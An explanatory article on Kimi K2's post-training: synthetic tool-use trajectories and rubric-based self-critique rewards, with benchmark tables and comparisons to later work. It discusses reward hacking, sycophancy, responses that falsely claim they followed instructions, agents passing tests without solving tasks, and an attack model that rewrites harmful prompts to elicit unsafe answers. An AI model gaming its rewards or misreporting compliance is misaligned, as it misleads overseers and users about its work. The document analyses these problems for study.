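# How Kimi K2 was trained to use tools and to judge its own answers

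## What is Kimi K2, and what problems were its training methods meant to solve?

Kimi K2 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it on 11 July 2025 as an "open-weight" model, meaning anyone can download the trained network and run it. Moonshot built K2 mainly to work as an agent, which carries out a task by operating other software, such as a search engine or a code editor, over many steps. Moonshot trained K2 partly by generating examples of tool use for it to imitate. It also had K2 score its own answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for a story or advice, and trained the model on those scores.

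### The release and the technical report

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded Moonshot in March 2023, and the company launched its chatbot, Kimi, that October. Kimi ranked third in China by monthly users in August 2024 but had fallen to seventh by June 2025. Reuters, in *China's Moonshot AI releases open-source model to reclaim market position* (2025), described Kimi K2 as Moonshot's attempt to regain its position. Commentators abroad compared K2 with the Chinese model DeepSeek, which had startled American companies that January. Semafor's *Chinese AI startup's low-cost model challenges US competitors* (2025) cited the newsletter Interconnects, which took K2 as proof that DeepSeek had not been a one-off.

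Moonshot AI's release post, *Kimi K2*, offered two models for download. Kimi-K2-Base is the model after the first and longest phase of training, for researchers who want to do the rest themselves. Kimi-K2-Instruct is the finished assistant, and the two methods were part of the training that turned the base model into it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that K2 was open-weight but not strictly open source. Its licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

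The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by Moonshot's researchers, describes the training. They posted the first version on 28 July 2025, seventeen days after the model's weights, and a second on 3 February 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the two methods comes from this report, so they rely mainly on the developer's own account. Anyone can test the finished model, but the direct way to learn what one method contributed would be to rerun the training without it, which would take Moonshot's data and a very large cluster of chips.

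K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens of text. It uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token because it has a mixture-of-experts design, in which nearly every layer of the network holds 384 small subnetworks and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. Many models in 2025 already wrote out a long chain of reasoning before replying, but K2 does not, and Moonshot AI called it a "reflex-grade model".

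The Kimi Team therefore compared K2 with other models whose reasoning mode was off. It reported that K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects, when it could use tools and had one attempt at each problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5%, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 38.8%. K2's result was very good for an open model in July 2025, but by November Moonshot was reporting 71.3% for a successor.

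### Three kinds of training, and what a tool call is

A language model's training starts with pre-training, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts each next token a little better. This phase can use trillions of tokens because nobody has to label the text. K2's pre-training text came from web pages, code, mathematics and reference material. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. When given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web.

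Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this: the developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. The arithmetic is much the same as in pre-training, but the set of texts is far smaller and more carefully chosen. The model learns the habits in its examples, including bad ones, so a developer who wants to teach it a skill first has to find or make demonstrations of that skill.

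Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to one request, and a scoring procedure gives each a number, called the reward. The update then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This requires only a way to tell better responses from worse ones, so no one has to supply a perfect response. The Kimi Team write that RL "is believed to" generalise better than SFT and to get more out of each token, which is a common opinion among developers rather than a measurement on K2.

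A language model can only produce text, so it relies on ordinary software outside the model to run tools. In a tool call, the model writes a short structured request that names a function and fills in its inputs, such as a flight search with two cities and a date. The software reads the request, runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model continues from. The model then makes another call or replies to the user. In one Moonshot AI demonstration, planning a trip to see Coldplay in London took 17 calls to search, calendar, email, flight, lodging and restaurant tools.

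To use tools, a model has to know which functions exist and what inputs they take. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common format for that information. A programmer who describes a tool in this format can offer it to any compatible AI application without writing a separate connection for each. MCP also led developers to publish tool descriptions in one format on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Moonshot collected more than 3,000 of them as raw material for K2's training.

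### Why examples of tool use are scarce

A base model's training data includes a lot of text about tools, such as manuals, source code and forum posts that explain what a booking function does and which inputs it accepts. The web has far fewer complete records of somebody using such functions to get a job done, with the customer's vague request, the first search, an error message, a question back to the customer, and a second search with a different date. A record of all of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results on one task is called a trajectory. People who change flights for a living don't write down their work in this form, and companies whose systems log it have good reasons to keep the logs private. The Kimi Team describe multi-step planning and tool use as rare in natural data and costly to scale.

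The Kimi Team says that cost, complexity, privacy and access make it difficult to record agents using real services at scale. To record ten thousand flight changes, a laboratory would need an airline willing to open its booking system, customers or actors to make the requests, and a way to undo every mistake. It would then have to do the same with a bank, a hospital and a warehouse, because an agent is of little use if it can handle only the tools it was trained on.

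Software development is an exception, because code is easy to run on an isolated copy of a computer and a test suite shows whether a change works. Moonshot used real execution for programming tasks. For much of the rest, it had language models play the users and make up the tools' results. This simulation yielded tens of thousands of training examples. But a simulated airline's responses come from a language model, so they may differ from a real airline's. The Kimi Team acknowledges that simulations are inherently limited in fidelity, and the value of the method depends on how much that limitation matters.

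### Scoring work that has no answer key

The second problem is that reinforcement learning depends on good scores, and only some tasks allow a verifiable reward, a score that comes from checking the result. A competition math problem has a known answer, and a program either passes or fails its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what it does. Moonshot AI gives mathematics and competition programming as typical tasks with verifiable rewards, and writing a research report as a typical task without one.

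Many requests include some requirements that code can check and others that it can't. If a user asks for a eulogy of under 300 words, a few lines of code can check the length, but someone has to read the eulogy to judge whether it is any good. Human readers are slow and expensive, and RL requires a very large number of scores. It also requires new scores throughout training, because the model's responses change and old ratings apply to texts it no longer writes.

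A second language model can read and score answers in seconds, but RL reinforces whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. If the judge overrates long answers, even by too little to notice in a single reading, longer responses score above the average slightly more often. Each update then makes them more likely, and after thousands of updates the model pads everything. The same can happen with a confident tone, or with a compliment to the user in the first line. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and sycophancy means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or usefulness.

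Moonshot expected some responses to contain false claims of having followed an instruction. It added a separate test to catch these, even for requests with explicit instructions, where checking is comparatively easy.

Other developers had worked on the problem for years before K2. In 2022, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People compared pairs of responses, a separate model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. This lets a limited number of human judgments provide rewards for many more responses, though the model being trained can still exploit the predictor's errors. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, replaced human comparisons about harmful content with a language model's comparisons, based on a short written list of principles. In January 2024, researchers at Meta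 and New York University published work on self-rewarding language models, in which a single model wrote responses, graded them and trained on its own grades over several rounds.

K2's method combines parts of the last two by using written criteria, or rubrics, and having the model under training act as the judge. The danger is that the same biases affect both its writing and its judging, so a model that favors grand phrases will write them and then reward them. Moonshot AI's main addition was to keep training the judge during RL with results from tasks that can be checked. The company describes this as using verifiable rewards to better estimate non-verifiable ones.

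How well that can work depends on how much the two kinds of judgment have in common. Practice at telling valid proofs from invalid ones plausibly helps a judge spot a bad argument in an essay, but it is much less clear why it would help in judging the eulogy.

### The order of K2's post-training

K2's post-training, meaning all the training after pre-training, had two main stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Moonshot used K1.5, its January 2025 model, and several in-house specialist models to write candidate responses to a wide range of requests, then had people or language models filter them. It added the manufactured tool-use trajectories as further examples for K2 to imitate. It also included public and in-house collections of human and other preferences between responses, so that K2 would be a competent judge before its judgments were used in training.

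The second stage was a single run of reinforcement learning that combined two kinds of task. Some, such as mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, had answers that could be checked. The others were open-ended requests, for which K2 wrote responses as the actor and ranked them as the critic. Training on both together allowed the checkable tasks to keep correcting the critic while it was in use.

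SFT has to come first because RL can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. If K2 failed all eight of its attempts at a task, every score would equal the average, and the update would have no direction. The same would happen if all eight succeeded. So the Kimi Team measured how often the SFT-trained model solved each mathematics, science or logic problem, and kept only problems of moderate difficulty for RL. Tool use is an extreme case because a model that has never seen a twelve-step booking will hardly ever complete one by luck. It needs examples before rewards can do much for it.

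The training stages are not as separate as this outline suggests. The Kimi Team write in their abstract that K2 also improved during RL through interaction with "real and synthetic environments", and the release post mentions RL as another use of the tool-use pipeline. But the checkable tasks they go on to describe for RL cover mathematics and logic, instruction following, faithfulness to a given text, programming and safety, and do not include simulated bookings or customer-service calls. K2's skill with tools may therefore come mostly from imitation, or a good part of it may come from RL on software tasks, where the model also had to run commands and react to the results. We can't tell which from a high score on a tool-use test alone.

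Moonshot has since added extended reasoning in K2 Thinking (November 2025) and image input in K2.5 (January 2026). Willison covered both as they came out. K2.6 followed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 in July 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced a version trained with far more reinforcement learning in October. The new model's weights were available by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

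## How does the pipeline manufacture examples of tool use, and did it work?

Moonshot's pipeline turns descriptions of tools into records of conversations in which an agent used those tools successfully. K2 learned to imitate these records during SFT. Some of the tool descriptions are real, and so is the code in the programming tasks. Language models supplied nearly everything else, including the simulated customers, the tools' outputs and the judgment of whether the agent had succeeded.

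### From tool descriptions to training examples

The Kimi Team began with more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub. These reflect what programmers like to build, such as database connectors, web scrapers and cryptocurrency tools. To cover other lines of work, the team used language models to generate more than 20,000 others. It started with broad categories such as financial trading and robot control, derived several specific applications from each, and then generated tools for each application. The generated tools extend to healthcare, factories, legal compliance and farming. The team says that the real and generated tools cover complementary areas, but it plots the two sets on separate maps, which can't show whether one fills the other's gaps.

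The next step produced thousands of agents. An agent here is a set of tools plus a system prompt, the standing instructions that give a model its role. The earlier release post, also titled *Kimi K2*, gave the smaller figures of hundreds of agents and thousands of tools. The pipeline may have grown after the post, or the post may describe an earlier version.

For each agent, the pipeline generated tasks ranging from simple to complex, each with a rubric listing the success criteria, the expected pattern of tool use and checkpoints. A language model played the user, with a particular personality and way of talking. When the agent called a tool, a simulator made up the result. The simulator updated its state after each call, so a room booked in one step could be unavailable in the next. It also added controlled randomness, so that some calls succeeded, some partly failed and some produced edge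 cases. A judge then compared the full record of each interaction, called a trajectory, with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the trajectories that met the success criteria.

### An invented example: booking a hotel

The Kimi Team print no sample trajectory, so this example is made up. An agent works as a booking assistant for a small travel agency and has three tools. One searches for hotels by city, date and price, one books a room, and one lists a guest's existing reservations. The task is to find a traveller a room in Lisbon for two nights from 14 March, for at most €150 a night. The rubric has three lines:

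1. The traveller ends up with exactly one reservation, for the right city, nights and price.
2. The agent searches before booking and gets the traveller's agreement to the total.
3. If a booking call fails, the agent looks for an existing reservation before trying again.

The simulated traveller is impatient and doesn't mention the price limit until the agent asks. The agent finds a room at €130 a night, and the traveller agrees to pay €260. When the agent books it, the simulator injects a partial failure by recording the reservation but returning a timeout error. In one run, the agent lists the traveller's reservations, finds the new one and passes on the confirmation number. The trajectory judge keeps this run. In another, the agent books again, the second call works, and the agent tells the traveller that everything is fine. The judge discards this run because the traveller now has two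 rooms.

The successful run shows K2 what to do when an error message doesn't make clear whether a call worked. A tool's manual often doesn't explain this. K2 is never trained on the unsuccessful run, even as an example of what to avoid.

### Why this is rejection sampling

The Kimi Team describe the process as large-scale rejection sampling, which means generating many candidates and keeping those that pass a test. Let $p(t \mid x)$ be the probability that the agent produces trajectory $t$ on task $x$, and let $a(t,x)$ be the probability that the judge accepts it. The accepted trajectories then follow the distribution

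$$p(t \mid x, \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(t \mid x)\,a(t,x)}{P(\text{accepted} \mid x)}$$

The filter favors the agent's better attempts, so K2 can become more reliable than the agent by imitating them. But filtering can't add behavior that the agent never shows, so if the agent never checks for an existing reservation, the filtered data won't include an example of that check, however many runs there are.

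The judge's mistakes also matter more on hard tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it accepts 95% of good trajectories and 10% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds in half its attempts, about 90% of the accepted trajectories are good. If it succeeds in only 5%, about two thirds of the accepted trajectories are bad, with the same judge. The Kimi Team report neither the acceptance rate nor the judge's error rate, so we don't know what share of K2's training trajectories on hard tasks were bad.

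### Are the interactions "verifiably correct"?

In their introduction, the Kimi Team say that the pipeline creates "verifiably correct" interactions. Given the steps involved, I think this claim is too strong for the simulated part.

One model writes the rubric, and another uses it to judge tool results that a model invented. The judge can check whether the record agrees with the rubric, but it can't check the record against a real hotel's bookings. If the first booking times out and the simulator loses track of it, the simulator may return an empty list of reservations, and an agent that books again will look correct. K2 then trains on an example in which the timeout was harmless. The models may also share a wrong idea of, say, how cancellation policies work, and nothing in the process would catch it.

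A program could check some simulated outcomes if the simulator stored its state in a structured form, for instance by counting the traveller's reservations, but the Kimi Team describe only the language-model judge.

In the programming trajectories, by contrast, the agent's commands really ran in sandboxes (isolated computers), and anyone with the same code and tests can rerun the tests. These trajectories can fairly be called "verifiably correct" in the limited sense that the code passed its tests, though tests can miss bugs. The Kimi Team don't say what share of the trajectories came from sandboxes, so it is unclear how much of the data fits that description.

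### The scores in July 2025

Tau2-Bench simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with a language model as the customer. ACEBench tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs, including when a request is incomplete or can't be met. The Kimi Team reported these scores, all in percent and with reasoning modes off:

| Test | Kimi K2 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Qwen3-235B |
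|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench, all tasks | 66.1 | 67.6 | 54.4 | 48.8 | 37.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 70.6 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 56.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 39.0 | 26.5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 65.8 | 57.0 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| ACEBench (English) | 76.5 | 75.6 | 80.1 | 72.7 | 70.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt as an agent | 65.8 | 72.5 | 54.6 | 38.8 | 34.4 |
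| SWE-bench Verified, one patch, no agent | 51.8 | 53.0 | 40.8 | 36.6 | 39.4 |

K2 beat both of the other open models on Tau2-Bench and ACEBench, but Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the first and GPT-4.1 on the second. These results, from the Kimi Team's own table, contradict their description of K2 as "substantially outperforming all baselines" on the two tests.

Much of K2's Tau2-Bench result comes from the telecom tasks, where it led DeepSeek-V3 by 33 points, compared with 1.5 points in retail. If the pipeline had taught a general skill with unfamiliar tools, the improvement might have been more even, although DeepSeek-V3 was already fairly good at the retail tasks.

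The two SWE-bench rows are better evidence that K2's training as an agent worked. K2 scored 14 points higher when it could run commands and edit files as an agent than when it had to produce a single patch. DeepSeek-V3 gained only 2.2 points and Qwen3 lost 5. K2 had evidently learned something about working with tools that the other two open models hadn't, though not necessarily from the simulated bookings and customer calls.

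The Kimi Team write that the manufactured trajectories brought "significant improvements" in tool use, but they give no figures. They also don't report an ablation, meaning a training run without the trajectories, which could show how much the trajectories contributed. They did run small-scale ablations of their optimizer and compare ways of rephrasing pre-training text. Moonshot also built a program that forces K2's tool calls into the required format as the model writes them, so some of K2's reliability in use may come from software outside the network.

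Another problem with using ACEBench to test the pipeline is that ACEBench's method of generating data inspired the pipeline. The training tasks may therefore resemble the test questions even if none of the questions leaked. Still, K2 led DeepSeek-V3 by only 3.8 points on ACEBench, compared with 17.3 on Tau2-Bench, so the scores show no obvious boost from the resemblance.

### Breunig's reading and the Cline figure

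Drew Breunig's *How Kimi K2 Became One of the Best Tool-Using Models*, published on 30 July 2025, is an early outside account of the pipeline. Breunig compared connecting a model to a pile of tools with handing someone a drill, explaining how it works and asking them to fix the sink. A model also has to learn when a tool is useful, and Breunig saw K2's training as a way to teach it that.

The pipeline may have worked only in part. The Kimi Team acknowledge that K2 can do worse on some tasks when tool use is enabled unnecessarily. The pipeline generated tasks to suit each agent's tools, so K2 may have seen few cases in which the best choice was not to use a tool.

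Breunig's summary differs from the technical report in two ways. Breunig says Moonshot grouped the real tools into clusters and generated the synthetic ones from those clusters. The Kimi Team say they started from predefined categories and used the clustering to illustrate the collection's variety. Breunig also lists mathematics among the areas with real execution environments, whereas the Kimi Team name coding and software engineering. But Breunig correctly placed K2 second on both tool-use tests.

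Breunig's evidence from everyday use comes from Cline, an open-source coding assistant. After more than a week of data from thousands of users, Cline reported that K2's edits failed at a rate "as low as" 3.3%, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's. That wording makes 3.3% a best case. The edits are search-and-replace operations, which succeed only if the model identifies the existing text precisely. The figure therefore shows that K2 could use an editing tool reliably, but not whether the new code was any good. Because the data covers only programming, it offers little evidence about the simulated half of the pipeline.

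### What later work changed

Moonshot AI had already expressed doubts about imitation in *Kimi Researcher*, about an earlier research agent. It argued that SFT data is tied to particular versions of tools and generalizes poorly as the tools change, while RL adapts better. Training K2 on thousands of varied tools was one possible remedy. By November 2026, *CoT-Proxy* (2026) was describing RL as the main route to agents that handle long tasks, and imitation of a stronger model's trajectories as the cheaper alternative. Its own experiments used imitation, and found that a student model could learn from the teacher's actions without seeing its reasoning.

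Simulated tools remain useful for testing at scale, but the results need careful interpretation. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that closely resembles K2's pipeline. Kimi K2.5 wrote almost 5,000 workplace scenarios across nine occupations, carried them out, and simulated the tools and the user. A language-model judge gave it an average of 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow, yet only about 60% of the required tool calls were correct. A judge that looks mainly at the overall course of a task could therefore accept many trajectories with wrong details. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, though, because a model wrote that too.

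Running real code creates its own problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which despite its name describes another developer's models, reports that the team mistakenly put the code in the same folder in every training trajectory, and the model "learned this too well". For its RL tasks, the team required tests that failed on the original code and passed with a known solution. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which several agents attempt each coding task and a separate agent inspects their work and the environment for errors and for ways to pass without solving the problem. For other kinds of work, DeepSeek collects failures from employees and partners who use the model in their jobs, then reconstructs the conditions so that a new model can practise on them. These tasks are based on problems that real users had, which K2's simulator could only approximate.

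*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), on training agents with RL in high-fidelity environments, points out that tool use requires planning and recovering from errors as well as knowing the interface. A simulator can give a model plenty of practice at planning, but the value of its practice at recovery depends on the quality of the simulated errors.

Moonshot's later models also moved further toward RL. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which the model divides a complex task into subproblems and works on them at the same time. For K3, Moonshot generated tasks on a large scale for general reasoning, general agents and coding agents, according to a company statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights RL in all three areas, with sandboxes whose state persists over long tasks.

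A commentary, *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), describes a check on the final state of the environment, such as whether the tests pass or the right database records have changed. The hotel agent that booked twice would fail this check because the database contained two reservations, however convincing its message to the traveller. The commentary also describes training K3 in several agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, so that the model wouldn't depend on one program's tool names and prompts. K2's score had depended on the program used. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the Kimi Team measured 30.0% for K2 in Moonshot's own agent program and 25.0% in the benchmark's default one. GPT-4.1 scored 8.3% and 30.3% respectively.

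Real environments cost more to run than a model that simulates their replies. Moonshot's sandbox system for K3, AgentENV, can pause a virtual computer while the model is thinking, freeing its processor and memory for other tasks, and resume it afterwards. Leiphone's *Kimi K3 发布 47 页技术报告，最有价值的创新点是这些* reported in July 2026 that Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes during K3's training and evaluation.

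## How does one training stage reward both checkable and open-ended work?

K2's reinforcement learning run included tasks as different as Sudoku and short stories. It calculated rewards differently for checkable and open-ended tasks, but used both kinds of reward in the same update.

### The tasks with checkable results

In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team describe five groups of tasks with "verifiable" rewards:

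| Task | What K2 has to do | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and logic | Solve problems of moderate difficulty, including number puzzles and questions that combine several tables | A known answer |
| Programming | Solve competition problems and fix issues from GitHub projects | Unit tests |
| Instruction following | Meet explicit and implied requirements, including over long conversations | Code for requirements such as length, a language model for subtler ones, and a check for false claims of compliance |
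| Faithfulness | Make only factual claims that the supplied text supports | A judge model that examines each sentence |
| Safety | Resist harmful requests disguised as fiction, role play or academic discussion | A judge model with a rubric, which gives a pass or a fail |

Only the first two groups are verifiable in the usual sense. In the other three, a language model's judgment determines some or all of the score.

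The faithfulness judge is a model that Moonshot trained to find factual claims with no support in the text K2 was given. It doesn't check whether the text itself is true, so if a document gives the wrong year for a battle, K2 can repeat that year and pass. K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, the test whose design inspired this judge, against 68.3 for DeepSeek-V3. The judge's reward may well have helped, but the Kimi Team didn't run an ablation to separate its effect from that of the rest of the training.

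Moonshot checks for false claims in instruction following because a model judge may accept a statement from K2 such as "as requested, I have kept this formal throughout" without verifying it. To find more such weaknesses, Moonshot fine-tuned a model to write instructions that probe particular failures, and added these to instructions from its own experts and from an automated method.

Moonshot used a similar approach for safety. People wrote the first prompts, on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model then rewrote them repeatedly to try to get an unsafe answer from the target model, and the judge decided whether the attack had succeeded.

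The programming rewards depend less on a model's judgment. The Kimi Team added human-written unit tests from the pre-training data to score competition problems more reliably. For software engineering, they turned GitHub issues and proposed code changes into working environments with tests, and could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once.

### How K2 judges its own answers

K2 first learned to judge responses from the preference data in the SFT stage. During RL, the critic ranks the actor's responses to an open-ended request by comparing them in pairs. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites K2's self-critique as an example of a generative reward model, which writes out its reasons before giving a preference. The Kimi Team don't say whether K2's critic writes out its reasons.

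The critic works from three sets of rubrics. The first set, the core rubrics, describes the qualities that Moonshot wants in its assistant:

1. Clarity and relevance. The response is succinct, deals fully with what the user wanted, and avoids long lists unless the request needs one. If the user has to choose between options, it gives one definite answer.
2. Conversational fluency and engagement. The response keeps a natural conversation going, offers useful observations, asks follow-up questions sparingly and suits its tone to the situation.
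3. Objective and grounded interaction. The response sticks to the request, without flattering the user or remarking on how odd or interesting the question is.

The second set, the prescriptive rubrics, is meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot published two of these rubrics: a response must not open with a compliment to the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how well it met the request. The second rule makes particular sense when a model is the judge, because a sentence such as "this answer covers every angle" does little for the user but might sway the critic.

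Moonshot's data team wrote the third set for particular kinds of request, and the company hasn't published it.

The Kimi Team list helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety as aims of the method, but the published rubrics don't cover creativity, factuality or safety. (The word "grounded" in the third core rubric refers to tone, not factual accuracy.) Safety has its own group of tasks with separate rewards, but to judge a short story, the critic has to rely mostly on the unpublished rubrics or its own judgment.

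Moonshot can mark a rubric as mandatory, but it deliberately lets K2 weigh the rubrics against its own taste, which the Kimi Team call its "internal priors". This presumably helps when the rubrics fit a request badly, but it also means that nobody can predict from the rubrics alone which response K2 will prefer.

The published text of the prescriptive rules may be incomplete. The Kimi Team write that these rules forbid hedging, and warn that this could make K2 overconfident, but neither of the two printed rules mentions hedging.

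Suppose a user asks for a short essay on whether a town should close its high street to cars. Essay A argues for closing it and reaches a clear conclusion. Essay B makes nearly the same case but starts by praising the question. Essay C lists twelve considerations, reaches no conclusion, and ends by saying it has covered all sides. The critic should prefer A to both. It will probably prefer B to C, which breaks one prescriptive rule and is also less clear. But if A got the traffic figures wrong, none of the published rubrics would penalize the error.

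### Training the critic on checkable tasks

Moonshot keeps training the critic during RL, using K2's latest attempts at the checkable tasks. The Kimi Team don't describe how the critic is updated. In a simple version, K2 might write two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the critic would pick the one it rates higher. The answer key would show whether it picked correctly, and training would make correct picks more likely.

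Using recent attempts is important because K2's mistakes change as it learns. Early in training, a wrong solution may contain an obvious arithmetic error. Later, wrong solutions look more like right ones, and a critic trained only on early mistakes would miss more of them.

The Kimi Team call this a closed loop, in which the critic's standards keep pace with the actor. They assume that better judgment of checkable work carries over to prose, but they don't test this. They also don't report how often the critic agrees with human readers, or whether the updates changed that.

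They also don't say which of the five groups supply the critic's training examples. Examples of spotting unsupported claims seem much more useful for learning to judge an essay than algebra examples, but their verdicts come from another model, so the critic could learn that model's mistakes.

It is also unclear whether the actor and the critic share one set of parameters during RL or are two copies of K2. If they share parameters, each update to K2's writing also changes its judging, which could get better or worse.

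### From scores to an update

For each request $x$, K2 writes $K$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over requests, $r(x,y_i)$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\bar r(x)$ is the mean reward of the $K$ responses. The probability of response $i$ is $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)$ under the model that generated it and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ under the model being trained. The positive constant $\tau$ limits how far the model being trained moves from the one that generated the responses.

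The response's advantage, $r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)$, is how far it scored above or below its group's average. The squared term is zero when the log of the probability ratio equals the advantage divided by $\tau$. In effect, the target probability for each response is its old probability multiplied by $e^{\text{advantage}/\tau}$.

If K2 makes four attempts at a mathematics problem and gets one right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If $\tau$ were 1, the target would be to make the correct attempt about 2.1 times as likely as before and each wrong one about 0.78 times as likely. With $\tau$ at 0.5, those factors would be about 4.5 and 0.61. The Kimi Team don't give the value of $\tau$ they used, and a single update moves the model only part of the way to the target.

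The three essays need an extra step, because the critic produces a ranking and the formula needs numbers. The Kimi Team don't explain how they convert the ranking into numbers. As an illustration, let each essay's reward be the share of its comparisons that it wins. Essay A wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C wins none, so the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Training makes A more likely and C less likely. The target for B is no change in its probability, even though its first line contains a compliment.

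Four wrong answers to the mathematics problem give K2 nothing to learn from. But if Moonshot used something like win shares, three terrible essays would produce the same rewards as three excellent ones, because win shares always average one half. Even if the three essays were about equally good, the critic's slight or arbitrary preferences would still produce advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, unless it declared ties or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A small bias in the critic would therefore have the most influence where the responses differ least in quality.

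The Kimi Team made three additions to keep performance improving across many kinds of task. They gave each type of task a token budget, and cut off and penalised responses that exceeded it. They added an auxiliary loss on hand-picked examples to keep K2 from forgetting good earlier data or fitting the RL tasks too narrowly. As training went on, they also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, so that K2 produced varied responses early and more consistent ones later.

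### Do strict and creative tasks train well together?

Several groups were turning rubrics into RL rewards in 2025, including Gunjal and colleagues with Rubrics as Rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest efforts, gives a reason to doubt Moonshot's choice of a single stage. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both together. When they trained a model on strict instructions and creative tasks at the same time, its overall performance often fell. They called this a "seesaw effect" and instead trained in two stages, first on strict tasks and then on creative ones.

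Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, got better results by training on a mixture of instruction following, writing and decision support. Both groups started from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, so their results can be roughly compared. The staged training of Huang and colleagues raised the model's score on a creative writing test by 4.1 points but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following strict instructions, by 1.9. The mixed training of Weng and colleagues raised these scores by 5.3 and 2.1 points. This shows that both scores can rise together, but not that mixing is better, because the groups also used different data and rewards. Unlike Moonshot, neither group mixed in mathematics or programming problems.

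The two groups also differ from Moonshot in how they score. Weng and colleagues fix the criteria for each prompt before the model writes. A judge then marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. The reward combines the weighted total of these marks with an overall mark for the response and, where the prompt sets strict limits, the results of code checks. Each response gets its own score. Three equally bad essays would therefore all score low, and there would be nothing to reinforce.

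They also tested the judge on its own, using RewardBench v2, which measures how well a reward system ranks responses. Their method raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's overall score as a judge from 66.3 to 78.1. The largest gain was on precise instructions, where code checks help most. Moonshot published no comparable figure for K2's critic.

Huang and colleagues deal with reward hacking more strictly. They looked through early training runs for responses with suspiciously high scores, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a rubric against them for all later stages. Failing a critical rubric like this one can cancel the rewards for everything else, whereas K2's critic may weigh a forbidden compliment against the essay's other merits. Huang and colleagues report that the new rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. They also found that using a single rubric risks exploitation,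 while adding rubrics indiscriminately helps only marginally.

### Should the judge change during training?

Moonshot updates the critic but, as far as it has described, not the rubrics. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Critic Falls Behind* that fixed criteria lose their value as an agent improves, because new failures replace the old ones. Their system keeps rewriting its list of weaknesses and uses the list to improve the agent's harness, the software around the model that manages its tools and memory. On unseen tasks, it beat the best competing method by 4.5 points with one model and 5.3 with another. The models never changed, so the result only indirectly supports updating a critic during RL. However, Chen and colleagues cite several projects that do adapt rubrics and model together.

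There is also a good argument for keeping the judge fixed while the model trains, because if the judge changes, a higher score may mean only that it has become easier to please. In *Reward Engine*, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore test each reward on labelled examples, including deliberate errors and near misses, and repair it where it fails. They accept a repair only if the reward is still correct on every example it got right before. They then freeze the reward and change it only between rounds.

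For 82.3% of pairs of results in one benchmark and 80.5% in another, the frozen rewards didn't reverse the official grader's order. Agents that used the rewards to revise and select their work also succeeded more consistently. But Feng and colleagues didn't use the rewards for RL, where a model would be much more likely to learn to exploit any flaw in them. Language models also produced the labels, so a wrong label could build a lasting mistake into the rewards.

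K2's critic changes throughout training, and if each reward resembles the share of comparisons an answer wins, the average reward stays at one half however good or bad the writing becomes. Moonshot would need an outside test to tell whether the essays were improving.

### Rewards in K2.5 and K3

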